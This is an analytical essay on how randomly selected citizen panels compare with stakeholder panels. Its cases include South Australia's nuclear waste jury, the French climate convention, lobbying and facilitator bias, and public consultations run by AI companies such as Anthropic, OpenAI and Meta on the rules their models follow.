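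### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In 2016, the South Australian government asked randomly selected citizens under what circumstances, if any, the state should pursue storing other countries' used nuclear fuel for payment. A royal commission had recommended that the state look into the idea. Few citizen panels have dealt with a harder technical question. A first jury of 52 people chose the issues to discuss, and a second, much larger jury met for six days over three weekends.

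The second jury had 328 members, according to *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* by Carson, research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which oversaw the project. Two-thirds of the jurors decided that the state should not go ahead, although the government wanted to keep the option open. A perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about five percentage points, so chance can't explain the result, and people have argued about the cause ever since.

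Jenke and Lawson, who head democracyCo, the firm that ran the jury, argue in *Opinion is King* that the jurors mastered the science. Fourteen witnesses from both sides spoke about safety, and one juror called them the most influential of all and was now satisfied about safety. Jenke and Lawson say the jury's report hardly mentioned it. The reasons they highlight are the lack of consent from Indigenous communities, doubts about the economic benefits and the modelling behind them, and distrust of the government.

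This account oversimplifies slightly, because the report includes safety among its reasons. Jenke and Lawson were also defending their own work. But if safety, which usually dominates public debate about nuclear waste, became one concern among several, the jurors had probably learned something.

The economic evidence was much weaker. Jurors chose the witnesses from a booklet of about 160 names and another 40 added late on the second day without biographies. Each juror marked their preferences with five stickers. Manning (2016), in *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury*, reports that they chose no economist who could explain the commission's financial modelling. The organisers brought in Mike Young, who had chaired the committee advising on the modelling, but he had only 12 minutes, while economists who opposed the plan had more than 100 minutes over the day.

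A small group could have had a large effect on such a ballot. Carson estimates that about 5% of jurors arrived with strong views, much like the wider community. That is around 16 people with 80 stickers between them, enough to give four witnesses 20 each if they acted together. If all the jurors voted, the average name received about eight. Some jurors told Manning that they had seen signs of tactical voting, though nobody has published the sticker counts.

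Later, some opponents of the plan put red dots on their name tags to signal "no". Carson calls this a "nightmare" and recorded about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. Random selection makes it harder for an interest group to place people on a panel, but it evidently can't stop members from forming a faction once they are on it.

The witnesses' opinions of the jury closely match their opinions of the proposal. Blandy (2016), who had testified against the proposal, praised the jury's courage and common sense in *Clear-headed citizens' jury refused to be dazzled*. In *Flawed jury process stacked the witness list*, Heard (2016), who supported further work on the proposal, blamed confirmation bias and pointed out that none of the critical economists specialised in nuclear fuel. Manning, who also wanted the state to keep investigating, thought the process had been chaotic. Their descriptions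 of the ballot and the speaking times are useful, but their opinions of the jurors' competence are weak evidence.

The jury's doubts about the modelling were at least reasonable. Manning writes that the commission and one of its consultants agreed that the financial model needed more testing, and Heard also thought the economic case needed more work. Both sides could accept that the forecast was uncertain, but they disagreed about whether the possible profit justified spending more public money to check it. That is partly a judgment about risk, and nuclear economists have no special authority to make it.

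Trust is harder to assess. Used fuel stays dangerous for far longer than any government lasts, so whether the state could manage a huge project honestly and competently was clearly relevant, although some critics treat trust as the opposite of evidence. Jurors could also have said yes with conditions, such as an independent operator. Most still said no, perhaps because they didn't trust the government to respect such a condition.

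But some of the distrust came from the process itself. Carson says that the government's publicity often seemed promotional, and some jurors took it as proof that the government had already decided. The first day's briefing explained how the royal commission had worked, but citizens wanted to know what the state would build. One juror, quoted in Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018), learned a great deal about the nuclear fuel cycle and left "extremely distrustful of the nuclear industry". A distrustful vote was therefore not necessarily a sign of ignorance.

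The result counts against the idea that a commissioner can easily get the answer it wants from a citizen panel. South Australia's government set the question, paid for the jury and supplied much of the background information, but the jury still decided against it. The government's heavy-handed publicity may even have helped its opponents.

### Panels on gene editing and synthetic biology

Organisers of more recent panels on biotechnology have often chosen people who already know something about the subject. In September 2022, a UK jury spent four days discussing whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow gene editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions (Wellcome Connecting Science, *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing*, 2023). Genetic Alliance UK, which represents patient groups, helped recruit the jury. All 22 members had first-hand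 experience of genetic conditions, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute.

These jurors answered to no organisation, but they weren't a cross-section of the public either. They most resembled patients on a health committee, with knowledge that most people lack and a personal stake in the answer. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) found that the jury brought out diverse views among patients, and that experts thought its recommendations offered something distinct to policymakers. It also found that diversity did not guarantee equal participation, and facilitators had to help some members to be heard. The jury is good evidence that people affected by a technology can add to what experts know, but weaker evidence of how people with no connection to genetic disease would cope.

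A panel's name can be misleading too. In January 2024, the International Union for Conservation of Nature held a "Citizens' Assembly" in Bangkok on synthetic biology (the redesign of living things) and its consequences for conservation. The participants listed in the published recommendations (IUCN, 2024) include an official from the US State Department, another from Kuwait's environment authority, and members of conservation groups in Oman, Ghana and Croatia, each listed under an IUCN member organisation. By the usual definition this was a stakeholder panel, so its success or failure is not evidence about how well panels of lay citizens work.

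### Can citizens do more than choose among experts?

A sceptic could accept that citizens learn quickly and still argue that they never judge the technology themselves. When two economists disagree about the cost of storing used fuel, panel members can't check either calculation, so they believe the economist who seems more trustworthy. On this view, a citizen panel's technical conclusions are only second-hand opinions, and a government would do better to ask the experts directly.

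Much of this is true. Camden's citizens couldn't test a claim about pig viruses, and their liking for kindly doctors shows how irrelevant clues can affect people's judgment. But government ministers are in the same position, as are most specialists outside their own field. The NICE economist and the Catholic doctors' representative on the kidney project couldn't have checked the virology either. Someone also has to choose which experts to ask, and that person usually lacks the relevant training.

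Citizens can also do some things that don't depend on choosing an expert. They can decide how to weigh safety against the number of lives saved. They can question a value that specialists have unknowingly built into their methods, as the Danish panel did. They may also know things that the specialists don't, such as how a family would react to being asked for a relative's organs.

These arguments don't help when all the experts are wrong in the same way, or when an organiser has invited only one side. It therefore matters a lot who selects the witnesses. Danish panels choose from a list the organisers compile, while South Australia's jurors had to choose from 200 names in very little time. Citizens who choose freely may hear mainly from one side, as happened at the German conference on stem cells.

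Heard's comparison with a court suggests a compromise. Supporters and opponents could each nominate their best witnesses and have equal time, and the citizens could call a few more of their own. Before the final vote, specialists from both sides could check the draft report for factual errors, as long as the citizens kept control of the wording. The citizens would still rely on experts for the facts, but opposing experts would be in the room to point out each other's mistakes.

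## How organised interests act on citizen panels from outside

Some people who address a citizen panel have a financial or political reason to want a particular answer. A lottery makes it hard for companies and campaign groups to choose the panel's members, but they can still try to influence the question the panel is asked, the witnesses and briefing papers, the facilitators, the members' conversations between sessions, and what the government does with the report.

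The French Citizens' Convention for Climate offers evidence on most of these routes. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in 2019 after the "yellow vest" protests, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 citizens chosen by lot worked out how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) draws on observations and surveys by a team of 30 researchers. Jean-Michel Fourniau, who co-wrote it, also sat on the committee that ran the convention, so the article isn't a fully independent assessment of the organisers.

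### The question

Public authorities commission most climate assemblies in Europe, according to Griessler (2026). An organised interest that wants an assembly to consider a different question therefore has to persuade the authority or the organisers it appoints. In France, organised interests were among the organisers. The prime minister named two people from think tanks to chair a governance committee, and the two chairs appointed 13 others from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Fourniau argues from experience on that committee that anyone who wants permanent citizens' assemblies has to deal with the power involved in steering them.

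The committee divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and labour. This focused the convention on how people use energy and largely left out how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power. That may have suited people who didn't want citizens to discuss nuclear power, but Giraudet and colleagues report no evidence that anyone lobbied for this division. There are also innocent explanations, such as the difficulty organisers have fitting such a broad subject into the time available, which Elstub and Escobar point out in *The future of climate assemblies*.

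The committee didn't fully control the agenda. The organisers wanted the convention to consider the carbon tax, and at the first session 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising it. At the second, a few members took the tax off the agenda by angrily interrupting a discussion of it among economists, and nobody raised the subject again. By the last session, 57% of those voting favoured waiting five years before discussing any increase.

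### Witnesses and briefing papers

Organisers usually ask interest groups to testify, and sometimes to help with the briefing papers. Hendriks (2002), in *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups*, describes a case in which one side refused. In late 2000, the environment minister of New South Wales, Australia, commissioned an independent review of a proposed refundable deposit on drinks containers. Environmental groups and local councils supported the deposit, while drinks and packaging companies opposed it. The review included a citizens' jury, and Hendriks managed that part of the research.

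The organisers held four meetings with the interest groups, mainly to prepare the background papers. The companies became increasingly hostile. They argued that their market surveys already showed what the public thought, attacked the organisers' competence, and lobbied the premier and the environment minister. The government kept supporting the review, and the companies withdrew a week before the jury met.

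To keep the evidence balanced, the organisers then barred the groups that were still willing to speak. Officials and academics presented the positions instead, and the jurors were frustrated that they couldn't question the groups. By staying away, the companies had also kept their opponents from speaking. An organiser could prevent this by announcing in advance that if one side withdraws, someone else will present its case and the other side will still appear.

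Hendriks attributes the hostility mainly to what the companies stood to lose. In a citizens' jury, groups used to negotiating with ministers become witnesses, while the citizens deliberate. Taking part also makes the result look more legitimate, even if it goes against them. Most groups still join such forums, because otherwise the citizens may not hear their views. A group with little access to ministers has less to lose, although in New South Wales both sides asked why the government should consult people who knew nothing about the issue. This single case, described by one of its organisers, shows that a boycott can work but not how often groups try one.

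In France, the problem was how the governance committee chose the speakers. It did not consistently explain its choices or distinguish academics from advocates, and it did not act on several of the members' requests for particular speakers. Experts who disagreed usually spoke in turn and could not challenge each other's evidence. Yet 92% of the 65 members who answered a survey at the last session named outside experts among their most important sources.

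The researchers also saw advisers push for some measures and dismiss others, and the facilitators didn't always step in. The researchers think the proposals on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected experts' views, whereas those on speed limits and the food industry were quite different from what most experts had suggested. The experts clearly had influence, but it's unclear whether any used it on behalf of an interest with money at stake.

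Organisers often seem not to explain how they choose witnesses. Roberts (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, reviewed 23 citizen panels, found that organisers took great care to recruit representative citizens, and called on them to publish how they choose witnesses too. Salamon (2025), in *The role of experts in climate assemblies*, also analysed 23 panels. According to Elstub and Escobar's summary, that study found that organisers of British climate assemblies give too little thought to equality and diversity among witnesses and rarely, if ever, report openly on how they consider them. Both studies are about diversity, not lobbying. They suggest that an outsider would often be unable to detect a slanted witness list, but they do not show that the lists are slanted.

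### Facilitators

The best experimental evidence concerns facilitators. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) split 107 Yale students into 24 small groups to discuss two real decisions about their course, including whether to write three short papers or one short and one long. Graduate students moderated, and the researchers randomly assigned each moderator to be neutral or to favour one option. The partisan moderators read out three scripted arguments, at the start, middle and end of the discussion, and nodded or shook their heads as the students talked. The students then voted by secret ballot. They knew that the result would bind the whole class, but not that they were in an experiment.

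Most students initially wanted three short papers rather than one long one. In the groups with neutral moderators, support for the long paper hardly changed, going from 8 of 41 students to 7. In the groups whose moderator argued for the long paper, it rose from 4 of 32 students to 12, ending 20.5 percentage points higher than in the neutral groups. The effect was almost as large, at 19.8 points, when moderators argued for the less popular option in a second decision, about exams.

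Spada and Vreeland didn't adjust for the way members of a group influence one another. But if differences between groups accounted for a tenth of the variation in votes, that adjustment would widen the margins of error by only about 16%. The effect on the first decision, controlling for students' initial preferences, would still be statistically significant.

It is unclear what the effect means for a citizen panel. The moderators gave their opinion and an argument together, so the students may have deferred to them or found the argument convincing. Undergraduates may also defer to graduate students more than adults would to a facilitator. But the moderators said the script left them feeling "paralyzed", and a facilitator with more freedom could probably shift opinions more. A shift of 20 points didn't change the majority at Yale, but it would overturn a 60–40 majority.

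Spada and Vreeland also describe a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the organisers randomly assigned civil society leaders and public officials to moderate discussions of economic priorities. Differences between the moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' answers. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, Spada attended meetings at which residents helped decide the city's budget, and heard moderators warn that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects.

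The moderators in Porto Alegre were protecting the body that ran the process. There is only suspicion that companies or campaign groups place their own facilitators on citizen panels. Hendriks and Carson (2008), in *Can the market help the forum?*, report that governments and advocacy groups both create demand for commercial firms that design and facilitate such events. A firm that hopes for more work has a reason to please its client, but this is not evidence that it is biased. Spada and Vreeland recommend warning participants that moderators can influence them, and assigning moderators at random to make it harder for outside interests to target them.

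### Contact between sessions

The French organisers encouraged members to meet businesses, unions and politicians between sessions. Gaborit, Jeanpierre and Rozencwajg (2022), in *Les frontières négociées des assemblées citoyennes* ("The negotiated boundaries of citizens' assemblies"), explain that the convention needed allies if its proposals were to have any political weight, but it also had to look free from outside influence if people were to trust its discussions.

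Organised groups made better use of this openness than the general public did. The members made little use of the about 3,400 contributions sent through the convention's website, but they occasionally mentioned proposals that well-known organisations had published on their own websites and social media. From the sixth session, the governance committee made the group discussions and drafting confidential to keep outsiders from influencing the content of the measures.

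The clearest evidence of outside influence concerns climate activists. According to Elstub and Escobar, *Between closure and openness*, by Rozencwajg, Gaborit and Jeanpierre, illustrates how activists affected the members' idea of the common good and some of their proposals. This doesn't mean that activists had more influence than industry. For their earlier article, the same three researchers interviewed seven members of the convention, three members of its governance committee and eight activists, but they list no interviews with industry lobbyists, so they were more likely to notice what activists had done.

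Contact may matter less at other assemblies. *Integrating citizen deliberation into climate governance* (Boswell 2022) compared six national climate assemblies and found that their links with political institutions, public debate and civil society varied widely. Lobbyists have little opportunity to approach the members of a short panel if those members stay anonymous, though outsiders can still leave one-sided leaflets on the tables, as senators did in Ireland.

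### After the report

Macron had promised to submit the convention's proposals "without filter" to the government, parliament or a referendum. In June 2020 he accepted 146 of the 149 and rejected three. He said that a 4% tax on dividends would harm French competitiveness, that a lower speed limit on motorways would repeat an earlier mistake, and that a new preamble to the constitution would place nature above all liberties. The government then reworked the proposals into a bill. Members of the National Assembly proposed more than 7,000 amendments, and parliament agreed on a final law in July 2021.

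The convention's members had met again that February and rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. About 20 of them lowered the average by giving zero to many measures, apparently in protest, no matter how closely the government had followed the proposals.

It is plausible but unproven that lobbying weakened the law. Affected companies had an obvious reason to lobby against the proposals, and many businesses would have welcomed the rejection of the dividend tax. But Giraudet and colleagues don't trace any change to a lobbyist, and Macron had his own reasons to be wary of speed limits, which had helped set off the yellow vest protests. Researchers could test the idea by comparing the drafts and amendments with the texts that companies and campaign groups sent to ministers and members of parliament.

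It isn't clear how much the government weakened the proposals. The government estimated that the bill's measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target, and the High Council on Climate, an advisory body, suggested the true figure was lower. But nobody had calculated the combined effect of the convention's original proposals, so they might have fallen short too. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith report in *Policy impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (2025) that more detailed recommendations got a better response. Smith says in Missions Publiques' *Citizens’ assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope* that the convention had more impact than most commentators believe.

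Opponents can also attack a panel's reputation. In a French survey in autumn 2020, 74% of people who had heard of the convention doubted that its members were representative. But more than 65% of all respondents supported each measure proposed for a referendum.

Opponents might attack a panel by presenting it as a party project. Two British survey experiments, in 2022 and 2023, each described a local climate assembly to 1,500 people and randomly varied three details: whether residents or councillors had pushed for it, whether Labour or the Conservatives ran the council, and whether the other party objected. The party in charge made little difference by itself. When the other party objected, left-wing people tended to become more favourable to a Labour assembly and right-wing people to a Conservative one, but the effects were modest and inconsistent. A public row between parties may therefore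 divide opinion about a panel without discrediting it among everyone.

In the first experiment, 65% of respondents thought the council should adopt only the recommendations that most councillors agreed with, and 30% thought it should adopt all the panel's recommendations. If most people think politicians should choose among a panel's proposals, lobbyists can try to influence that choice without having to discredit the panel.

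### Compared with having a seat

An organised interest can obtain a seat on a stakeholder panel. Its delegate hears every argument, can object to a draft before it becomes public and, if the panel works by consensus, can block it. A trade association with a seat can also still lobby over the question the panel is given, recommend experts and press the minister afterwards. Random selection removes the seat, the most direct route to influence, so the important question is whether citizens are more vulnerable than delegates to the other routes.

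Anyone who reads a stakeholder panel's membership list can see that an oil company took part, even if other ties, such as a patient group's funding, are harder to find. But someone who suggests a witness to a citizen panel's organisers or talks to a member between sessions may leave no public trace. Organisers could publish a log of these contacts and their reasons for choosing each witness.

Walking out can also have more effect when a group has no seat on the panel than when it has one. The drinks companies silenced their opponents by leaving, whereas the American talks on facial recognition continued after the privacy groups left.

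A delegate to a stakeholder panel may serve for years, so an interest group can benefit repeatedly from a good relationship with one. Most citizen panels break up after a few weekends, which ends any influence over their members. The commissioners and the firms that run the panels remain, so they are better long-term targets.

### Measuring how often capture happens

Nobody appears to have measured how often organised interests capture either kind of panel. To calculate a rate, researchers would take all panels of one kind, over a certain period, that dealt with a question in which an organised interest had a stake. They would then work out the share in which such an interest changed the conclusion by controlling the agenda, the information or the membership. Openly persuading members who had also heard the other side would not count as capture.

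To measure how organised interests affect citizen panels from outside, researchers would need a complete list of panels, since the famous ones may be unusual. They would also need a record of what each interest wanted beforehand and an estimate of what the panel would have concluded without interference. The estimate is the hardest part, because a panel may reach the conclusion an industry wanted because the industry was right.

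Existing figures cover only parts of this outside influence. The share of patient groups that take money from drug companies measures opportunities for influence, not how often anyone used them successfully. The Yale experiment measured what a partisan moderator can do, but nobody knows how many panels have one. If 10% did, and those moderators reversed the conclusion in a quarter of cases, the rate of capture through facilitators would be 2.5%, but both inputs are guesses.

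A commissioner could get better figures by running several panels on the same question. Some would have a neutral briefing and facilitator, while others, chosen at random, would have a briefing or facilitator supplied by one side. Running both kinds with citizens and with delegates would show which group is easier to steer. The organisers would have to tell participants about the slant afterwards and keep the slanted panels' advice out of the real decision. Auditors could then examine ordinary panels to estimate how often anyone tries to steer them this way.

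Even if auditors examined 30 randomly chosen panels and found no capture, the true rate could still be almost 10%. To reliably distinguish a 10% rate in one kind of panel from a 20% rate in the other, they would need about 200 panels of each kind, all with records good enough to show whether capture had occurred.

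## Panels that advise on the values of AI systems

Companies that build AI systems write rules for how the systems should behave, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request or stay neutral in a political argument. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. Both companies have asked members of the public for advice on these rules. Unlike NICE, which sought advice on drugs that other organisations made, an AI company usually wants advice about its own product.

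### One question for jurors and practitioners

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has come close to asking both kinds of panel the same question about AI. In 2019 it was preparing guidance on how organisations should explain decisions made by AI, for instance to a rejected job applicant. *Project explAIn* (2019) describes how the ICO helped to commission two citizens' juries and then invited practitioners to three roundtables.

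The juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, rather than using a lottery. They picked 36 of the 451 applicants to match England's population and the range of public opinion on automation (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). After hearing one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations, jurors chose between three imaginary systems in four situations. The table shows their votes.

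| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors wanted accuracy when a wrong answer could kill someone and the patient could do little with an explanation, but a rejected applicant or an offender could use an explanation to challenge the decision or to improve.

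Both juries had the same witnesses, facilitators and timetable, but they voted differently on job applicants. Fourteen of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three. If the jurors had voted independently, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, though this was the widest gap in four comparisons. A company that ran only one jury could easily have mistaken either result for the public's view.

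The three roundtables took place a month later, one for data scientists, one for executives, and one for lawyers, consultants and data protection officers. People from the private sector held 43 of the 57 places. Practitioners agreed with jurors that the need for an explanation depends on the situation, and generally thought the jurors' demands were modest. They also raised problems that an organisation would worry about, such as revealing trade secrets or helping people game the system. One pointed out that if more people knew their rights, more would use them, which some organisations might not want.

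Some executives also spoke against their own interests, saying that organisations blamed technical difficulty for not explaining decisions when the real obstacle was cost. Practitioners asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the misdiagnosed patient. Some added that highly accurate systems can often provide explanations, so the choice between accuracy and explanation was partly artificial. As theory predicts, people who knew the field noticed the skewed briefing sooner than newcomers did.

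This is still not a fair comparison of openness. The practitioners did not vote on the four situations or answer a survey before and after. They reacted to the jurors' conclusions, and each roundtable was much shorter than a jury. Van der Veer and colleagues also cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but it did not include a trade-off with accuracy.

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the juries' findings in writing their guidance that organisations should consider the context when they explain a decision. But the practitioners had said much the same, so it's unclear how much the jurors influenced the guidance.

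### What AI companies have asked the public

According to *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy by 2024. The projects vary widely in how much deliberation they involve.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked an online sample of about 1,000 American adults to draft a constitution for an AI model, as Tech Policy Press recounts. The participants proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals but did not discuss them. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests and was about as capable as the other. This "Collective Constitutional AI" was an experiment, but Anthropic later added one principle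 from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's project two years later involved even less contact between participants. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave their reasons. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

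The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it is a share of answer pairs, random guessing would produce 50%. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some of them, postponed others and rejected the rest. The discussion that a citizen panel would have had took place inside the company, where reviewers weighed the public's preferences against dangers that nobody could see in a single answer, such as the mass manipulation that permissive rules might allow. If participants had heard about those dangers, they might have changed their minds or thought the company was exaggerating. OpenAI didn't show them the final proposals, and it says future work should allow more time for deliberation.

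Meta's forums, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab designs, involve discussion. The first, in 2023, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots, according to Stanford CDDRL. The second, held in Nigeria, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India and South Africa, covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum on agents with 503 people from the United States and India. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants read a briefing, talked in small groups online and questioned experts. They favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and became more open to medical and financial uses if the user had to approve the final step.

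Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarises these findings but doesn't name any product or rule that the company changed because of them. Stanford has announced a larger forum with more companies for 2026.

A separate Meta forum that month asked 319 Americans about glasses with built-in AI, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published their answers from before and after the forum. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36% to 24%. So the participants did not simply endorse what was most convenient for Meta, which sells such glasses.

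Some of the changes are smaller than they look. Support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose from 59% to 68%, but the average score barely moved. Most of the new supporters probably came from the 11% who started with no opinion, since only 2% had none at the end.

The share of participants who thought AI had good effects on their lives also rose in all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Participants may have learned about uses they hadn't known of, or the briefings may have made AI sound attractive. A control group can rule out outside news as the cause, but not a slanted briefing, because only the participants receive it.

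### National panels and the idea of a global assembly

Governments have also held panels on AI. Belgium organised one in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate laws. Citizens chosen by lot met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April. Petit and Oleart, who observed the meetings, accuse the organisers in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) of "citizenwashing", meaning using citizens to make a settled policy look democratic. They argue that the framing and process steered citizens towards existing EU policy on investment and business partnerships, which large technology companies had lobbied to shape.

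The accusation is partly convincing. EU negotiators had agreed on the main AI law, the AI Act, in December 2023, so the citizens had little chance of changing it. But Petit and Oleart accept that citizens agreeing with current policy is not wrong in itself. To show that the organisers caused the citizens to agree, researchers would need to compare the panel with a similar one given a different briefing. Two observers with a critical theory of such panels may also have noticed steering more readily than open debate.

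In October 2025, Stanford held a deliberation about Colorado's act on algorithms that make important decisions about people. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Legislators wrote the proposals, so a project like this depends less on what a company wants to know.

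The table compares the main public projects. The Belgian panel is the only one of them that clearly used a civic lottery.

| Project | Participants | Selection | Deliberation | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English juries, 2019 | 36 | Adverts, then quotas | Five days in person | Informed the regulator's guidance |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | Online sample | None; proposed and voted | One principle in Claude's constitution |
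| Belgian panel, 2024 | Belgian citizens | Lottery | Three weekends in person | Largely matched existing policy |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 | Recruited English readers | None; ranked answers alone | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Industry-wide forum on agents, 2025 | 503 | Representative samples | Online groups | No named change at Meta |

The two projects that clearly affected a company's rules involved no discussion, while the forums that included discussion have had less evident effect. This may be because principles and ranked answers are easy to turn into instructions for a model, whereas a preference for "safeguards" leaves engineers with much more to decide.

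There are several plans for a worldwide panel. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out five options for involving the public, including a transnational assembly chosen by lot, with local assemblies that anyone could organise. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on the subject.

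Landemore (2026) makes the most ambitious case for a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development and promised access for independent evaluators. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own standards can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want an assembly independent of companies and governments to do so. Choosing its members by lottery would make it hard for any one country to fill the seats with its supporters, but Beijing and Washington would also have to trust whoever ran the lottery and briefed the members.

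### Codes and expert councils

The largest stakeholder exercise in this field produced the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how companies can comply with the AI Act's rules on models such as those behind chatbots. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others took part, and 13 independent experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission published the final text in July 2025.

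The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the process favoured large companies. AI developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants could often do little more than send written comments and vote for questions in crowded online meetings. The Commission explained that the developers had workshops because they were the main companies that would have to follow the code.

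Only the developers know in detail how they test their models, which is a good reason to consult them. That exclusive knowledge also creates the conditions for information capture, although the developers' extra access doesn't prove that they weakened the text.

Unlike members of an American negotiated rulemaking committee, participants had no veto, but companies could still refuse to sign. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Campaign groups could make no equivalent threat. The AI Act limited what companies could gain by refusing, because they would still have to show that they obeyed it. There is no such pressure behind a voluntary accord like the one that several chief executives signed with the White House in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

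AI companies also set up small councils of outside experts. Google announced one on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested against one of its members. In October 2025, OpenAI appointed eight specialists to advise it on well-being and said that it remained responsible for its decisions. Unlike an American agency that negotiates a rule, a company can pick whomever it likes and dissolve the council whenever it chooses. These advisers may still be frank, but outsiders can't tell what they recommended unless the company or the advisers publish it.

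### When the company is the commissioner

When an AI company runs its own panel, a lottery keeps the company from picking the members, but the company still chooses the question. Meta's participants, for example, considered three options for recording with AI glasses, all based on the assumption that people would wear the glasses.

Sharing control of a forum reduces the risk that its sponsors will bias it. At the industry-wide forum, academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing, and Stanford ran the event. Stanford researchers also reported the results of the first Meta forum in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Involving six companies makes it harder for one of them to promote its own product, but gives less protection on questions where all six want the same thing, such as lighter regulation.

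A company that commissions a panel can act on its advice faster than a government can. Ireland's assemblies needed parliament, and sometimes a referendum, to act on their advice, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its Model Spec after an internal review. But the company can ignore a panel just as quickly, and unlike a minister, it doesn't have to answer to voters. It could at least promise in advance to publish the advice and give its reasons for rejecting any of it.

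The affected public is also much larger. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which proposes using AI platforms to consult the world quickly. That would reach far more people than an assembly could, but it would put the AI companies in charge of asking the questions and collecting the answers.

Another difficulty is that a small panel drawn at random from the whole world would leave out many countries. A draw of 100 people would include about four Americans, and a country of ten million people would have an 89% chance of having nobody on the panel. In OpenAI's project, by contrast, about a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has 4% of the world's population. Stakeholder panels can also overrepresent rich countries, since the organisations with the staff to follow AI policy are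 mostly there. Several national panels answering the same question would at least show where countries disagree, which a single global vote could hide.

AI can change while a panel is meeting. OpenAI notes that it generated the answers in its study before it introduced a new method for training models to respond safely. The English jurors compared systems that gave explanations with systems that didn't, but today's chatbots will produce an explanation for almost anything, and a juror would now want to know whether it was true. Advice on a trade-off, such as how much accuracy to give up for an explanation that people can challenge, should stay useful longer than advice on a particular feature.

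### AI as briefer and moderator

AI is also starting to take over work from facilitators and briefing papers. On Stanford's platform, an automated moderator manages the speaking queue, encourages quiet participants to speak, steps in when someone is uncivil and helps each group write its questions for the experts. At the forum on AI glasses, 56.5% of participants also used a chatbot that answered questions using the briefing materials.

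AI can help a panel by enforcing equal speaking time without getting tired, and participants may ask a chatbot questions they would be embarrassed to ask a professor. However, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Unlike those systems, Stanford's chatbot was not meant to persuade people, but an unintended slant in its answers could still influence participants.

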